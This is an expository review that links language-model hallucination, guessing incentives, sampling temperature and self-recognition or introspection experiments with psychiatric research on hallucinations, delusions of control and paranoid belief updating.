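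Later training could teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90 per cent sure. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would lose two points on average.

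Unlike the precision account, this explanation allows that the model's beliefs can be accurate, and the error arises when the model turns an uncertain belief into a definite statement. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. An overly precise prior should have produced the same date each time. The varying dates suggest a very imprecise belief and a strong tendency to answer anyway. Experiments on hearing voices also have to separate what people perceive from what they are willing to report.

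Willingness to answer can make a large difference by itself. Let a model's guessing rate be the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Suppose that a model's confidence in its best answer is well calibrated and evenly spread between 0 and 1 across the questions, and that it answers whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The share of questions on which it answers wrongly is then $(1-t)^2/2$, and the share it declines is $t$, so its guessing rate is

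$$\frac{(1-t)^2/2}{(1-t)^2/2+t}.$$

The rate is 53 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 4 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. Two models with the same beliefs could therefore invent answers at very different rates.

A high guessing rate on questions asked without a document is therefore weak evidence for the precision account, because the model has no document to neglect. A defender could say that the model's priors about facts it does not know are too precise, but would need to measure that precision separately from the guessing it is meant to explain.

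Guessing does not explain every invention. A model that is guessing should give varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly, as happened with the birthdays. Hu and colleagues tried three methods that use signs of uncertainty to detect a small Llama model's wrong answers to the scientist questions. The methods had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than chance, and the researchers note that these errors are often confident. A penalty for wrong answers would do little to prevent confident errors, because it discourages only the answers a model is unsure of.

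Researchers could test how much guessing contributes by keeping one model fixed and changing only the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. If willingness to guess matters, the model should guess less as the penalty rises, while the probabilities it assigns to the candidate answers stay the same. If the precision account is right, models that rarely guess should also follow a document more closely when it contradicts what they learned in training.

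### Temperature and dopamine

Some writers see a precision control in a setting that every language model has. Before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score, called a logit. The sampling temperature $T$ determines how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of candidate $i$. With three candidates whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

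| Temperature | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading candidate and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the order of the candidates. If the leading candidate is false, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 can raise the chance of a false answer from 67 to 87 per cent. Lowering the temperature prevents errors only when the leading candidate is right and sampling would sometimes have picked a wrong one.

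De Boer and colleagues compare temperature with dopamine, which in network models of the brain regulates gain, or how strongly a neuron's output responds to its input. Some predictive coding theories hold that dopamine adjusts precision in this way. De Boer and colleagues call the analogy functional rather than mechanistic, since temperature is a single number and dopamine acts through several types of receptor in different brain regions.

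The mathematics of the two is partly the same. When there are only two candidates and their logits differ by $d$, the probability of the leading one is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which is also a common formula for a model neuron with input $d$ and gain $1/T$. A low temperature therefore corresponds to a high gain. This is the reverse of what one might expect, because increased dopamine activity is associated with hallucinations, whereas developers usually lower the temperature to make a model's output more reliable. There is similar evidence from memory. Healthy people who took L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made more false positives on a hard version of Schnider's picture test than when they took a drug that blocks dopamine.

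The effect of gain also depends on where it acts. Suppose a signal differs from its absence by 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Tripling the gain of the neuron that receives them changes these numbers to 6 and 3, so the signal is no easier to detect. But if later stages add noise with a standard deviation of 2, tripling the gain raises the ratio of signal to total noise from 0.9 to 1.7, because it amplifies the signal but not the later noise. De Boer and colleagues describe a 1990 model by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in which gain improved detection in a network but not in a single unit. Temperature acts after the network has finished its calculation for a token, so it resembles gain in a single unit. It can affect later tokens only through the token that is sampled.

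Temperature differs from precision mainly in that it cannot shift the balance between prior and evidence. If a logit is the sum of a contribution from the weights and a contribution from the document, dividing by $T$ scales both by the same factor. In the Gaussian example with precisions of 4 and 1, a temperature of one half would double them to 8 and 2. The gain would stay at one fifth and the estimate at 2, and only the estimate's precision would double, whereas in psychiatric accounts of hallucination the estimate itself has to change.

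Other ways of choosing tokens do shift the balance. In context-aware decoding, a program runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference between the two results:

$$z_i^{\text{new}}=z_i^{\text{with}}+\alpha\,\big(z_i^{\text{with}}-z_i^{\text{without}}\big).$$

Suppose the logits without the document are again 2, 1 and 0, and the document supports the second candidate but raises its logit only to 1.8. The first candidate is still more probable, at 0.51 compared with 0.42, and no temperature can reverse this order. With $\alpha=1$, the new logits are 2, 2.6 and 0, and the second candidate becomes more probable, at 0.62 compared with 0.34.

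If the model combines its information as Bayes' theorem prescribes, the difference between the two sets of logits is the evidence from the document. The method then multiplies the weight of this evidence by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the prior unchanged, as a higher sensory precision does. In the Gaussian example, $\alpha=3$ would raise the precision of the reading from 1 to 4 and move the estimate from 2 to 5. The difference between the logits is also closely related to Bhatt's uptake, so it can be used both to detect neglect of a document and to correct that neglect.

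This gives researchers a precision-like control for language models, although the program applies it from outside the model. Correcting an error this way would not show that the model has its own precision-like quantity, or that a fault in that quantity caused the error. The control also amplifies the document's influence whether or not the document is correct. If the document is wrong and the model would have answered correctly from its weights, raising $\alpha$ will make the answer false.

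## Failing to recognise one's own output

Some symptoms of psychosis involve a mistake about the source of an experience. A person with a delusion of control may lift an arm and feel that somebody else moved it. In thought insertion, a person believes that someone else put a thought in their mind. Hearing voices may involve the same mistake, if the voices are the person's own inner speech. According to the comparator theory, all three symptoms occur because the brain fails to predict the results of its own actions. Language models face a related problem because their output becomes part of their next input.

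### The comparator theory of agency

People who speak also hear themselves, and the brain has to treat that sound differently from somebody else's voice. The theory explains this in four steps:

1. The motor system sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the command to the sensory areas. Researchers call the copy an efference copy or a corollary discharge.
2. The brain uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel or sound like.
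3. A comparator subtracts this prediction from the sensation that arrives.
4. If the two match, little remains. The sensation is faint, and the act feels like the person's own. If they do not match, the sensation keeps its strength and seems to come from outside.

Let $s$ be the sensation, $\hat s$ the prediction, and $k$ the share of the prediction that reaches the comparator. What remains is

$$e = s - k\,\hat s .$$

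Suppose a speaker's own voice has a loudness of 10 at the ear and the brain predicts 9. If the copy of the motor command is intact, $k$ is 1 and the brain subtracts the whole prediction, leaving a loudness of 1. If the copy is lost, $k$ is 0 and the full 10 remains, as it would if another person had spoken. A delusion of control has the same explanation. The arm goes where the person meant it to, but no prediction cancels the sensation of movement.

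Applying the theory to voices requires also assuming that inner speech is an action with its own efference copy. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described thought as our most complex motor act. *The phenomenology of auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia* traces the theory of voices to Feinberg and notes that the underlying idea has critics. The idea has some physiological support, since according to *A primer on corollary discharges*, a signal from the motor cortex precedes both inner speech and speech aloud. *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* gives thought echo as a symptom that fits the theory well, because patients hear their own thoughts spoken by an outside voice.

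This account, in which a prediction is missing or too weak, is compatible with the one in which people hear voices because an expectation is too strong. A brain could have both faults at once, because the first prediction is about what a person's own action will cause and the second is about what is out there to hear.

In active inference, the brain also dampens sensations during action, but it does so by lowering their precision rather than by subtracting a prediction. Subtraction should dampen only the predicted sound, whereas lowering the precision of hearing should dampen any sound that arrives at that moment.

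### Inner speech in the laboratory

In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested the theory with electrodes on the scalp. They measured the N1, a brief dip in voltage soon after a sound begins, which is normally smaller for a person's own speech than for the same sounds from another source. Participants watched a line move across a screen. When it reached a mark, they silently said "ba" or "bi", and at the same moment their headphones played one of the two syllables. In other blocks they only listened.

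The 43 healthy participants had a smaller N1 response when the syllable they said silently matched the one they heard than when the two differed or when they only listened. A general loss of precision would have reduced the response to matching and differing syllables alike, so this result favours a prediction specific to the silent syllable. *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* adds that a changed expectation of hearing some sound does not seem to cause the effect, which leaves an efference copy as a possible cause.

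The 55 patients who were currently hearing voices showed the opposite pattern, with a larger N1 when the syllables matched. This result supports a link between voices and inner speech, but a lost copy would not produce it. With $k$ at 0, a matching syllable should cause the same response as passive listening. A larger response would require $k$ to be negative, as if inner speech added to the sound instead of cancelling it.

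Whitford and colleagues expected the 44 patients without current voices to resemble the healthy group, but their N1 was smaller when the syllables differed. Of these 44 patients, 28 had heard voices in the past, so the two patient groups may differ less in their tendency to hear voices than their labels suggest. The patients with current voices also took higher doses of antipsychotics on average.

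A failure to dampen inner speech also does not explain why someone hears words they did not mean to say. In *Impaired motor-to-sensory transformation mediates auditory hallucinations*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose that the motor system sends two signals. A general signal that speech is coming dampens hearing, while a specific one makes the auditory cortex more sensitive to the planned syllable. They suggest that in people who hear voices, the general signal fails and the specific one also increases sensitivity to sounds the person did not plan. The auditory cortex would then represent unplanned sounds, with nothing to mark them as self-made.

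They tested this in 20 patients who heard voices and 20 who did not, playing sounds while the patients prepared to speak. When the patients knew only that they would soon speak, neither group showed the dampened response to the sounds that healthy people had shown. This is uncertain for the patients who did not hear voices, because a direct comparison with healthy people found no significant difference. When the patients knew which syllable they would say, those who did not hear voices responded more strongly to that syllable, as healthy people do, while those who heard voices responded more strongly to the other syllables.

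The two experiments are hard to combine. In healthy people, silently saying a syllable dampened the response to it, but preparing to say one aloud strengthened the response. In patients who hear voices, the stronger response was to the matching syllable in one experiment and to syllables that didn't match in the other. Timing could explain these differences, because Whitford and colleagues played the sound at the moment of inner speech, whereas Yang and colleagues played it before speech. Until the theory predicts when a copy should dampen the response to a sound and when it should amplify it, almost any difference between patients and healthy people could count as support.

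### Objections to the theory

Rossetti, Musco and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Sense of Agency in Schizophrenia*, studied movement instead of speech. People usually judge the delay between a voluntary action and its result to be shorter than it is, which is called intentional binding. Thirty patients and 30 healthy people pressed a switch, and a bulb lit up 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. In other trials, the switch moved by itself and took the finger with it. Healthy people judged the shortest delay to be briefer when they had pressed the switch themselves. The patients showed no reliable difference at any delay, and neither their medication dose nor the length of their illness explained this.

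Poor time perception may partly explain the result, because patients who were better at judging the interval between two flashes did show binding. Rossetti and colleagues also found no relation between binding and the symptoms that the theory is supposed to explain, in which patients feel that something else controls their movements or thoughts. Only six of the patients had that feeling at the time, so the test was weak. Earlier studies do not settle the question. One found reduced binding in patients with delusions of control, while another found increased binding in patients with similar symptoms, though its healthy group did not show the usual effect.

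When asked directly whether they caused an event, however, people with schizophrenia tend to claim too much agency rather than too little. Rossetti and colleagues favour a model by Leptourgos and Corlett that is meant to explain both findings. In that model, weak predictions from motor commands leave many sensations unexplained. The brain compensates by giving more precision to its general beliefs about what causes what, which can make people claim events they did not cause and make them prone to hallucinations. Because the model combines weak predictions with overly strong beliefs, it covers more of the evidence but is harder to refute unless researchers measure each fault separately.

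A mismatch alone also does not explain a feeling of alien control. Someone who misjudges a stair feels an unpredicted jolt but does not conclude that another person moved their leg. The comparator can at most signal that something unexpected happened. Some further process has to attribute the event to another agent, and the theory leaves that process largely unexplained.

### Output that becomes input

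Kulveit and colleagues point out that a deployed language model does not separate its outputs from its inputs. They compare the model to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, as sometimes happens in a delusion of control. They suggest that marking which text came from the model and which from the user could reduce false statements.

The comparison treats two different failures as one. In signal detection terms, someone who could not tell their own actions from outside events would have a sensitivity of zero and would mistake each for the other. A person with a delusion of control makes the more specific mistake of disowning their own act.

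A chat model's context contains markers that show whose turn it is, and the network keeps the internal states it computed for earlier tokens and can read them at later steps. The model could therefore recognise its own output in at least two ways. It could use source memory to judge afterwards where a piece of text came from, or an online comparator to check each token against the prediction that preceded it. The comparator theory of agency is about the second process, so a failure of source memory would not by itself support the analogy.

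### Remembering who supplied a word

Reality monitoring is the psychological term for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's framework, people infer a memory's source from the memory itself. Memories of perceived things tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined things tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them.

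In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a version of a human test that uses pairs of related words. In each trial, the model either received both words and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to come up with the second. It then had to say whether the second word was external or internal.

When asked immediately, the models identified all of their own words. This required little memory, because the prompt visibly lacked a second word. Some models did worse on supplied words, partly because they did not always copy them correctly. If a model replaces a supplied word with its own and then calls the replacement internal, that answer is arguably right.

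In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about the source of the words. Without feedback, they now identified 38 per cent of their own words and 76 per cent of the supplied ones. They therefore answered "external" for 62 per cent of their own words and 76 per cent of the supplied ones, a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Most of the gap between 38 and 76 per cent reflects a bias towards answering "external". Most of the models had a sensitivity near zero, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

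People make the same kind of error on similar word pairs, more often mistaking imagined words for perceived ones. But they perform well above chance, unlike most of these models. The causes may also differ. People think of a closely related word so easily that their memory of it holds few traces of effort, which makes the word easier to mistake for one they read. The models' accuracy, however, hardly depended on how closely the words were related.

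A sensitivity near zero does not prove that a model has no information about the source. When Ranjan and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right, Gemma 3 12B's sensitivity on the shorter lists fell to −0.95. To score that far below zero, the model must have distinguished the two kinds of word but swapped their labels. They also left the context length at the software's default, so if a conversation exceeded it, the model would have had to answer without the original word pairs in its context.

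This experiment tests source memory. The models answered after many other exchanges, and the design does not show whether they compared each word with a prediction as they wrote it. If the conversation still fitted in the context, the models also had a complete record of who had supplied what. People in the human version have only their memories, so a model's failure may be closer to misreading a transcript than to misremembering.

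### Thoughts placed inside a model

Concept injection puts content into a model without writing it in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used it to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could report on their internal states. The researcher first records the model's internal activity as it is about to answer a prompt such as "Tell me about dogs", then subtracts the average activity for many other words. The result is a direction that represents the concept. The researcher adds this direction to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

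Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, production models never reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. In a related test, models could name a concept injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence word for word.

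Other researchers have reproduced the detection result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but persisted after controlling for a general tendency to say yes. Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms.

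Models that also accept images make it possible to ask whether a model confuses an injected thought with something it sees. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six. If $h$ is the activity at one position in the text and $\hat v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the injection changes $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v ,$$

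where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of $h$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the added part is a fifth as large as the original activity. The model then had to name the main object it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought.

When shown a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35 per cent of trials. It reported an injection in only 0.3 per cent of trials without one. Simple priming does not explain this. Given the same injection, the model produced the exact concept word 3 per cent of the time when asked only for the first word that came to mind, compared with 31 per cent when asked about its thoughts. None of the other five models demonstrably did better than this kind of baseline.

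Gemma's success rate at identifying the source fell from 35 to 3 per cent when the image showed an unrelated object. The share of trials in which its output described the injected concept as something it saw rose with injection strength, from 0 per cent at $\alpha=0.1$ to 23 per cent at 0.2 and 51 per cent at 0.4. The injection point also mattered, as these results with a grey image show.

| What the researchers added, and where | Reported the concept as seen | Reported an injection | Named the concept as a thought only |
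|---|---|---|---|
| A concept, while the model answered | 23% | 45% | 35% |
| A concept, at the positions that hold the image | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| A random direction, at the image positions | 0% | 46% | not applicable |

The random direction was four times as strong as the concept at the image positions, so the last two rows are not exactly comparable. Still, the model sometimes reported that something was wrong with its image, but never when the injection looked like an object. With the concept injected at the image positions, the model also mentioned it in 87 per cent of ordinary captions for photographs that did not contain it.

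Johnson and Raye's framework implies something similar in people, since an imagined thing with unusually rich sensory detail should be easy to mistake for a perceived one. The human evidence is mixed, because the White Christmas studies had conflicting results on whether people who reported hearing the song when it wasn't playing had more vivid imagery. Vividness is also self-reported, whereas $\alpha$ is the size of a change an experimenter makes, so the two scales may not measure the same thing. And people who see a laptop can usually think of an aeroplane and know which is which, but Gemma mostly could not, at least with the injection settings that worked best on a grey image.

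The wording of the prompt changed the results as much as the image did. The original prompt included a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without it, the success rate dropped to 10 per cent and the model claimed to see the concept in 65 per cent of trials. When the question about the injection came before the question about the image, the success rate was zero. Adding a direction associated with "yes" answers then raised it to 39 per cent, so the model still had information about the concept that it had not reported.

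These experiments test whether a model can identify the source of content present now, a form of reality monitoring that needs little memory. They do not test a comparator for the model's own actions, because the model did not cause the injection and had no command from which to predict it. A model that reports an injected thought is also correct, unlike a patient with thought insertion, who mistakenly reports that someone put a thought in their head.

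### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the comparator theory. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say it. Lindsey then repeated the test with the concept of bread injected into the model's activity before the forced answer. The model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why it had thought of bread.

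Injecting the concept after the forced answer did not have this effect, so the model's judgement depended on its internal state before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" was a sensible reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. It was greatest when the concept was injected just over halfway through the network, whereas models detected injected thoughts best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through. The two abilities therefore probably use different mechanisms.

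Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not find this effect in a version with images. They showed the model an object and wrote either the right name or a wrong one as its answer. The model rejected the wrong name in 99 per cent of trials, and injecting the concept for that name beforehand made it accept the name in at most 1.3 per cent. But the model could check the name against the image without relying on any earlier intention. Lindsey's question had no correct answer, so the model's earlier state was a more useful guide.

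G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, altered the record of the intention directly. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to choose a food and describe it, then to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the researchers supplied the opening "Haggis is", the model reported that someone else had written it. They then replaced the internal states stored for the original question with those from a question specifically about haggis, so that the stored plan matched the supplied opening. The model now reported the opening as its own. Across five topics, the probability it gave to someone else having written the opening was initially between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth.

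The researchers also did the reverse. They let the model choose a food freely and write its own answer, then swapped in the states from the haggis question. The model now reported that someone else had written the opening. This worked in all eight topics tested, though in some only with certain timings. Of these experiments, this one is the closest machine counterpart to a delusion of control, because the model attributed its own unchanged answer to someone else when the answer no longer matched the recorded intention.

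However, the swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. The model must therefore have made the comparison when it had to give a verdict, using its stored states. In the comparator theory, the comparison happens as the sensation arrives, and the feeling of agency follows automatically.

### A comparison made while writing

G. and Lindsey found signs of an online process too. The entropy of a model's probabilities for the next token,

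$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,$$

is the average surprise $S$ that the next token will have if the model itself draws it. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33, and its own choices will have an average surprise of 0.33. If another writer uses the two words equally often, the average is 1.20. A system that compared surprise with entropy over many tokens would therefore have evidence about whether it was reading its own output.

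When five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions, each had lower entropy, and so was more certain of the next token, on its own answers than on those of any other model. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. To examine the cause, the researchers added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and measured the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The results roughly followed a straight line, which can be written as

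$$H'-H \approx a\,(S-H)+\beta H .$$

Outside a chat, $\beta$ was close to zero, so if $a$ were 0.2, an entropy of 1 would rise to about 1.2 after a token with a surprise of 2, and fall to about 0.9 after one with a surprise of 0.5. In a chat, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also found internal activity that tracked the surprise of the latest token. Shifting this activity towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the model's output.

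With $\beta$ at zero, the equation has the same form as the rule for learning precision in Bogacz's scheme, with entropy in place of the variance and surprise in place of the squared error. This is closer to the theory than most comparisons of language models with brains, because it relates a measured error to a measured uncertainty. But the equation is a line fitted to the effects of single tokens, and it does not show that the network carries out the precision rule. These models also differ from the comparator theory, because a match between prediction and input makes their next prediction more certain instead of weakening a sensation.

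Kulveit and colleagues' remark therefore fits some models better than others. A version of Llama trained only to predict text showed almost no difference between its own answers and those of other models, but the difference appeared after further training as an assistant. In OLMo-3 32B, it first appeared when developers trained the model on example answers it had not written. Kulveit and colleagues expected self-awareness to grow as models observed the results of their own actions, but this simple form of self-recognition did not require that. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose own words alternate with long files and tool results, where mistaking the source of a text could do more harm.

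The model's running surprise signal turned out to be separate from its explicit verdict on whether it had written the text. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the haggis swap into a part carried by activity that tracks surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The surprise part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. People with schizophrenia show a similar split, with too little sense of agency on indirect measures and too much when asked directly. The comparator theory, by contrast, attributes disowned acts to a fault in the running comparison. Researchers could test that claim in a language model by suppressing the surprise signal while the model writes, then asking it whether the words were its own.

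## Beliefs that resist evidence or change too easily

Delusions are by definition hard to shift, yet in simple learning games, people with psychosis often abandon a correct belief sooner than other people. Predictive processing describes both problems in terms of the learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that a learner adds to its belief. The best rate depends on whether an unexpected result is more likely to be a fluke or a sign that the world has changed.

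### Noise and volatility

Suppose a commuter believes that a bus journey takes 20 minutes on average, and today it took 30. Let $P$ be the variance of the commuter's belief about the average, $r$ the variance of single journeys around it (noise), and $q$ the variance of the day-to-day change in the average itself (volatility). The update has the same form as the Gaussian rule for a fixed world, but the learning rate is now

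$$k=\frac{P+q}{P+q+r}.$$

If $P$ is 1, today's journey changes the belief as follows.

| Expected noise $r$ | Expected volatility $q$ | Learning rate $k$ | New estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 25.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.06 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.20 | 22.0 |

A commuter who expects noise, meaning random variation in travel times around an average, will adjust her estimate less after each journey, because one journey is then weak evidence about the average. If she expects volatility, meaning changes in the average itself, she will adjust it more, because old journeys are then a poor guide to today's. If she mistakes noise for volatility, she will keep revising a good estimate. The opposite mistake will lead her to keep an outdated one.

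If the commuter expects no change, the belief becomes more precise with every journey and the learning rate keeps falling. A commuter who started with no idea of the journey time would move the estimate by only a hundredth of the error on the hundredth journey. If the same commuter instead expected change, with $q$ equal to $r$, the rate would never fall below about 0.62.

*The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* (Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca, 2026) describes earlier work in which people adjusted their learning rates, giving new information more influence when the rules of a task were volatile and less when they were stable.

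### Paranoia in a card game

Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, asked whether paranoid people learn differently even when nobody could be threatening them. Players chose among three decks of cards 160 times, winning 100 points or losing 50 each time. At first the best deck won 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 and 10 per cent. Whenever a player had picked the best deck in nine out of ten turns, the decks swapped probabilities. Halfway through, the probabilities moved closer together without warning, to 80, 40 and 20 per cent.

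Thirty-two people played the card game in the laboratory, half of them with a mood disorder or a schizophrenia-spectrum illness. Another 307 played one of four versions online, and 73 of these scored high on a paranoia questionnaire. The more paranoid online players changed decks after 12 per cent of their wins, compared with 6 per cent for the others. Both groups stayed with a deck after a loss about equally often.

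A high learning rate alone would not produce this pattern. A win is evidence in favour of a deck, so a fast learner should be more inclined to stay with it. Reed and colleagues therefore fitted a three-level version of the hierarchical Gaussian filter, in which the top level represents how volatile the player thinks the game is. In the filter's standard form, the expected change in a deck's value is

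$$q=e^{\kappa\mu_3+\omega_2},$$

where $\mu_3$ is the believed volatility, $\kappa$ is how strongly that belief affects learning about the decks, and $\omega_2$ sets a background rate of change. A fourth parameter, $\omega_3$, determines how readily the belief about volatility itself changes. The model also makes choices more random as believed volatility rises, so a player who expects frequent change may leave a winning deck.

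In both the laboratory and the matching online version, paranoid players had a higher initial $\mu_3$, a higher $\kappa$ and a lower $\omega_2$. Reed and colleagues conclude that these players expected the game to be volatile and too readily mistook chance losses for real changes. Rats given methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people, showed the same pattern of parameters in a similar task with sugar rewards.

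These differences have opposing effects on learning, so expecting a volatile world does not necessarily mean learning faster. With the rats' average values after treatment, the formula gives an initial $q$ of about 0.68 for rats given saline and 0.27 for those given methamphetamine. The methamphetamine rats expected more volatility, but their low background rate more than cancelled the effect of that expectation on learning about each option. This rough calculation covers only the start of a session, but it fits the observation that these rats also persisted more after failures.

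The parameter estimates are also uncertain. Reed and colleagues simulated choices from each online player's fitted parameters in the matching version, then tried to recover the parameters from those choices. The correlation between the original and recovered values was 0.70 for $\omega_2$ and 0.31 for $\kappa$, but below 0.2 for both $\mu_3$ and $\omega_3$. The evidence for a strong prior on volatility thus rests on a parameter that the method could barely recover. The simulations reproduced the direction of the difference between the groups, but the simulated players switched far too often, after 24 per cent of wins in the less paranoid group and 43 per cent in the more paranoid one, compared with real rates of about 3 and 12 per cent in that version.

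### Different delusions, different learning

In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) repeated the game with a larger sample of 452 people, 181 of them at high risk of psychosis. Paranoid people again switched more after wins, and being at high risk made no difference by itself. The explanation for this behaviour replicated less well. The only parameter of the filter that differed with paranoia was $\omega_3$, and the higher $\mu_3$ and $\kappa$ found in the 2020 study did not reappear. The paper's text and correlations indicate that $\omega_3$ was lower in paranoid people, meaning that their belief about volatility changed more slowly, although a figure caption gives it as higher.

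The same people also took a test of blocking, a basic effect in learning. They played an allergist who had to work out which foods made a patient ill. First they learned that bananas caused the allergy. Then the patient ate bananas with mushrooms and became ill again. Since bananas already explained the illness, people should have learned little about mushrooms. For comparison, the patient ate avocado without harm and later became ill after eating avocado with peppers. Here people should have suspected the peppers.

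Paranoid people blamed the mushrooms too much and the peppers too little. A low learning rate can produce both errors. In the simplest version of the learning rule, each food has a weight, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the foods present. Every trial adds the learning rate times the prediction error to each of those weights. The study had ten trials in the first phase and six in the second. With all weights starting at zero, the rule gives these results.

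| Learning rate | Banana after phase one | Mushrooms after phase two | Peppers after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The slow learner has not finished learning about bananas, so some prediction error remains and drives learning about mushrooms. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues used a more flexible model and found that its fitted learning rate was indeed lower in paranoid people, but this link disappeared in a broader analysis that included depression and hallucinations.

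People with strong conviction in other delusion-like beliefs, for example that events have a special personal meaning, also blamed the mushrooms too much, but they learned normally about the peppers. A low learning rate cannot explain that combination. They differed instead in a fitted parameter that determines whether people also attribute an outcome to the second food when the first food already explains it. All these effects were small, accounting for 1 to 4 per cent of the variation, but they count against explaining every delusion by the same fault in learning.

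### Early and persistent psychosis

*Distinct alterations in probabilistic reversal learning across at-risk mental state* (Griffin, Diederen and colleagues, 2024) compared people at different stages of illness. One study included 29 people at risk of psychosis, 24 in a first episode and 30 healthy people. Another compared 31 people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia, all taking clozapine, with 29 healthy people. On each of 240 turns, participants saw one of two symbols and bet either £1 or 10p. One symbol led to a win 80 per cent of the time, and the other led to a loss equally often. The symbols swapped odds every 60 turns.

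First-episode patients made the better bet on 65 per cent of turns and healthy people on 77 per cent. The at-risk group, at 69 per cent, did not differ reliably from either. First-episode patients were more likely to abandon a correct strategy, even when it had just been rewarded. Patients with persistent illness switched more than their comparison group after every kind of outcome, including when switching was correct, and were about as accurate.

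The model that fitted best included a running estimate of confidence, $C$, between 0 and 1. When an outcome contradicts the current belief, the learning rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0}{1+\kappa_A C},$$

and when it agrees with the belief, the rate is $(\alpha_0+\kappa_A C)/(1+\kappa_A C)$. Here $\alpha_0$ is the rate at zero confidence and $\kappa_A$ is the influence of confidence. With $\alpha_0=0.3$, $\kappa_A=1$ and $C=0.9$, contradictory outcomes have a rate of 0.16 and agreeing ones 0.63. A confident learner therefore protects an established belief against noise, at the risk of keeping it after the world has changed.

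In earlier work with the same task, ketamine had weakened the influence of confidence in healthy people. Griffin and colleagues expected to find the same in early psychosis but did not. First-episode patients differed only in choice temperature, which sets how consistently people act on what they believe. It enters the same formula as a language model's sampling temperature. People who have learned the same thing can therefore differ in how consistently they bet. If a symbol has a learned value of 0.6, someone with a temperature of 0.3 has an 88 per cent chance of making the large bet, while someone with a temperature of 0.6 has a 73 per cent chance.

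Simulations recovered only one of the model's five parameters well, baseline choice temperature, and it was unrelated to the severity of delusions. In persistent schizophrenia, confidence had less influence on choice temperature, as it does under ketamine, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Within that group, patients with delusions were closer to healthy people on this measure than patients without delusions, whereas they should be further away if the reduced influence explained delusions.

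None of these games tested a delusion directly. A person could keep switching card decks and still be certain that the neighbours are plotting. To connect the switching to the delusion, researchers would have to measure how the same person updates both beliefs related to the delusion and unrelated beliefs.

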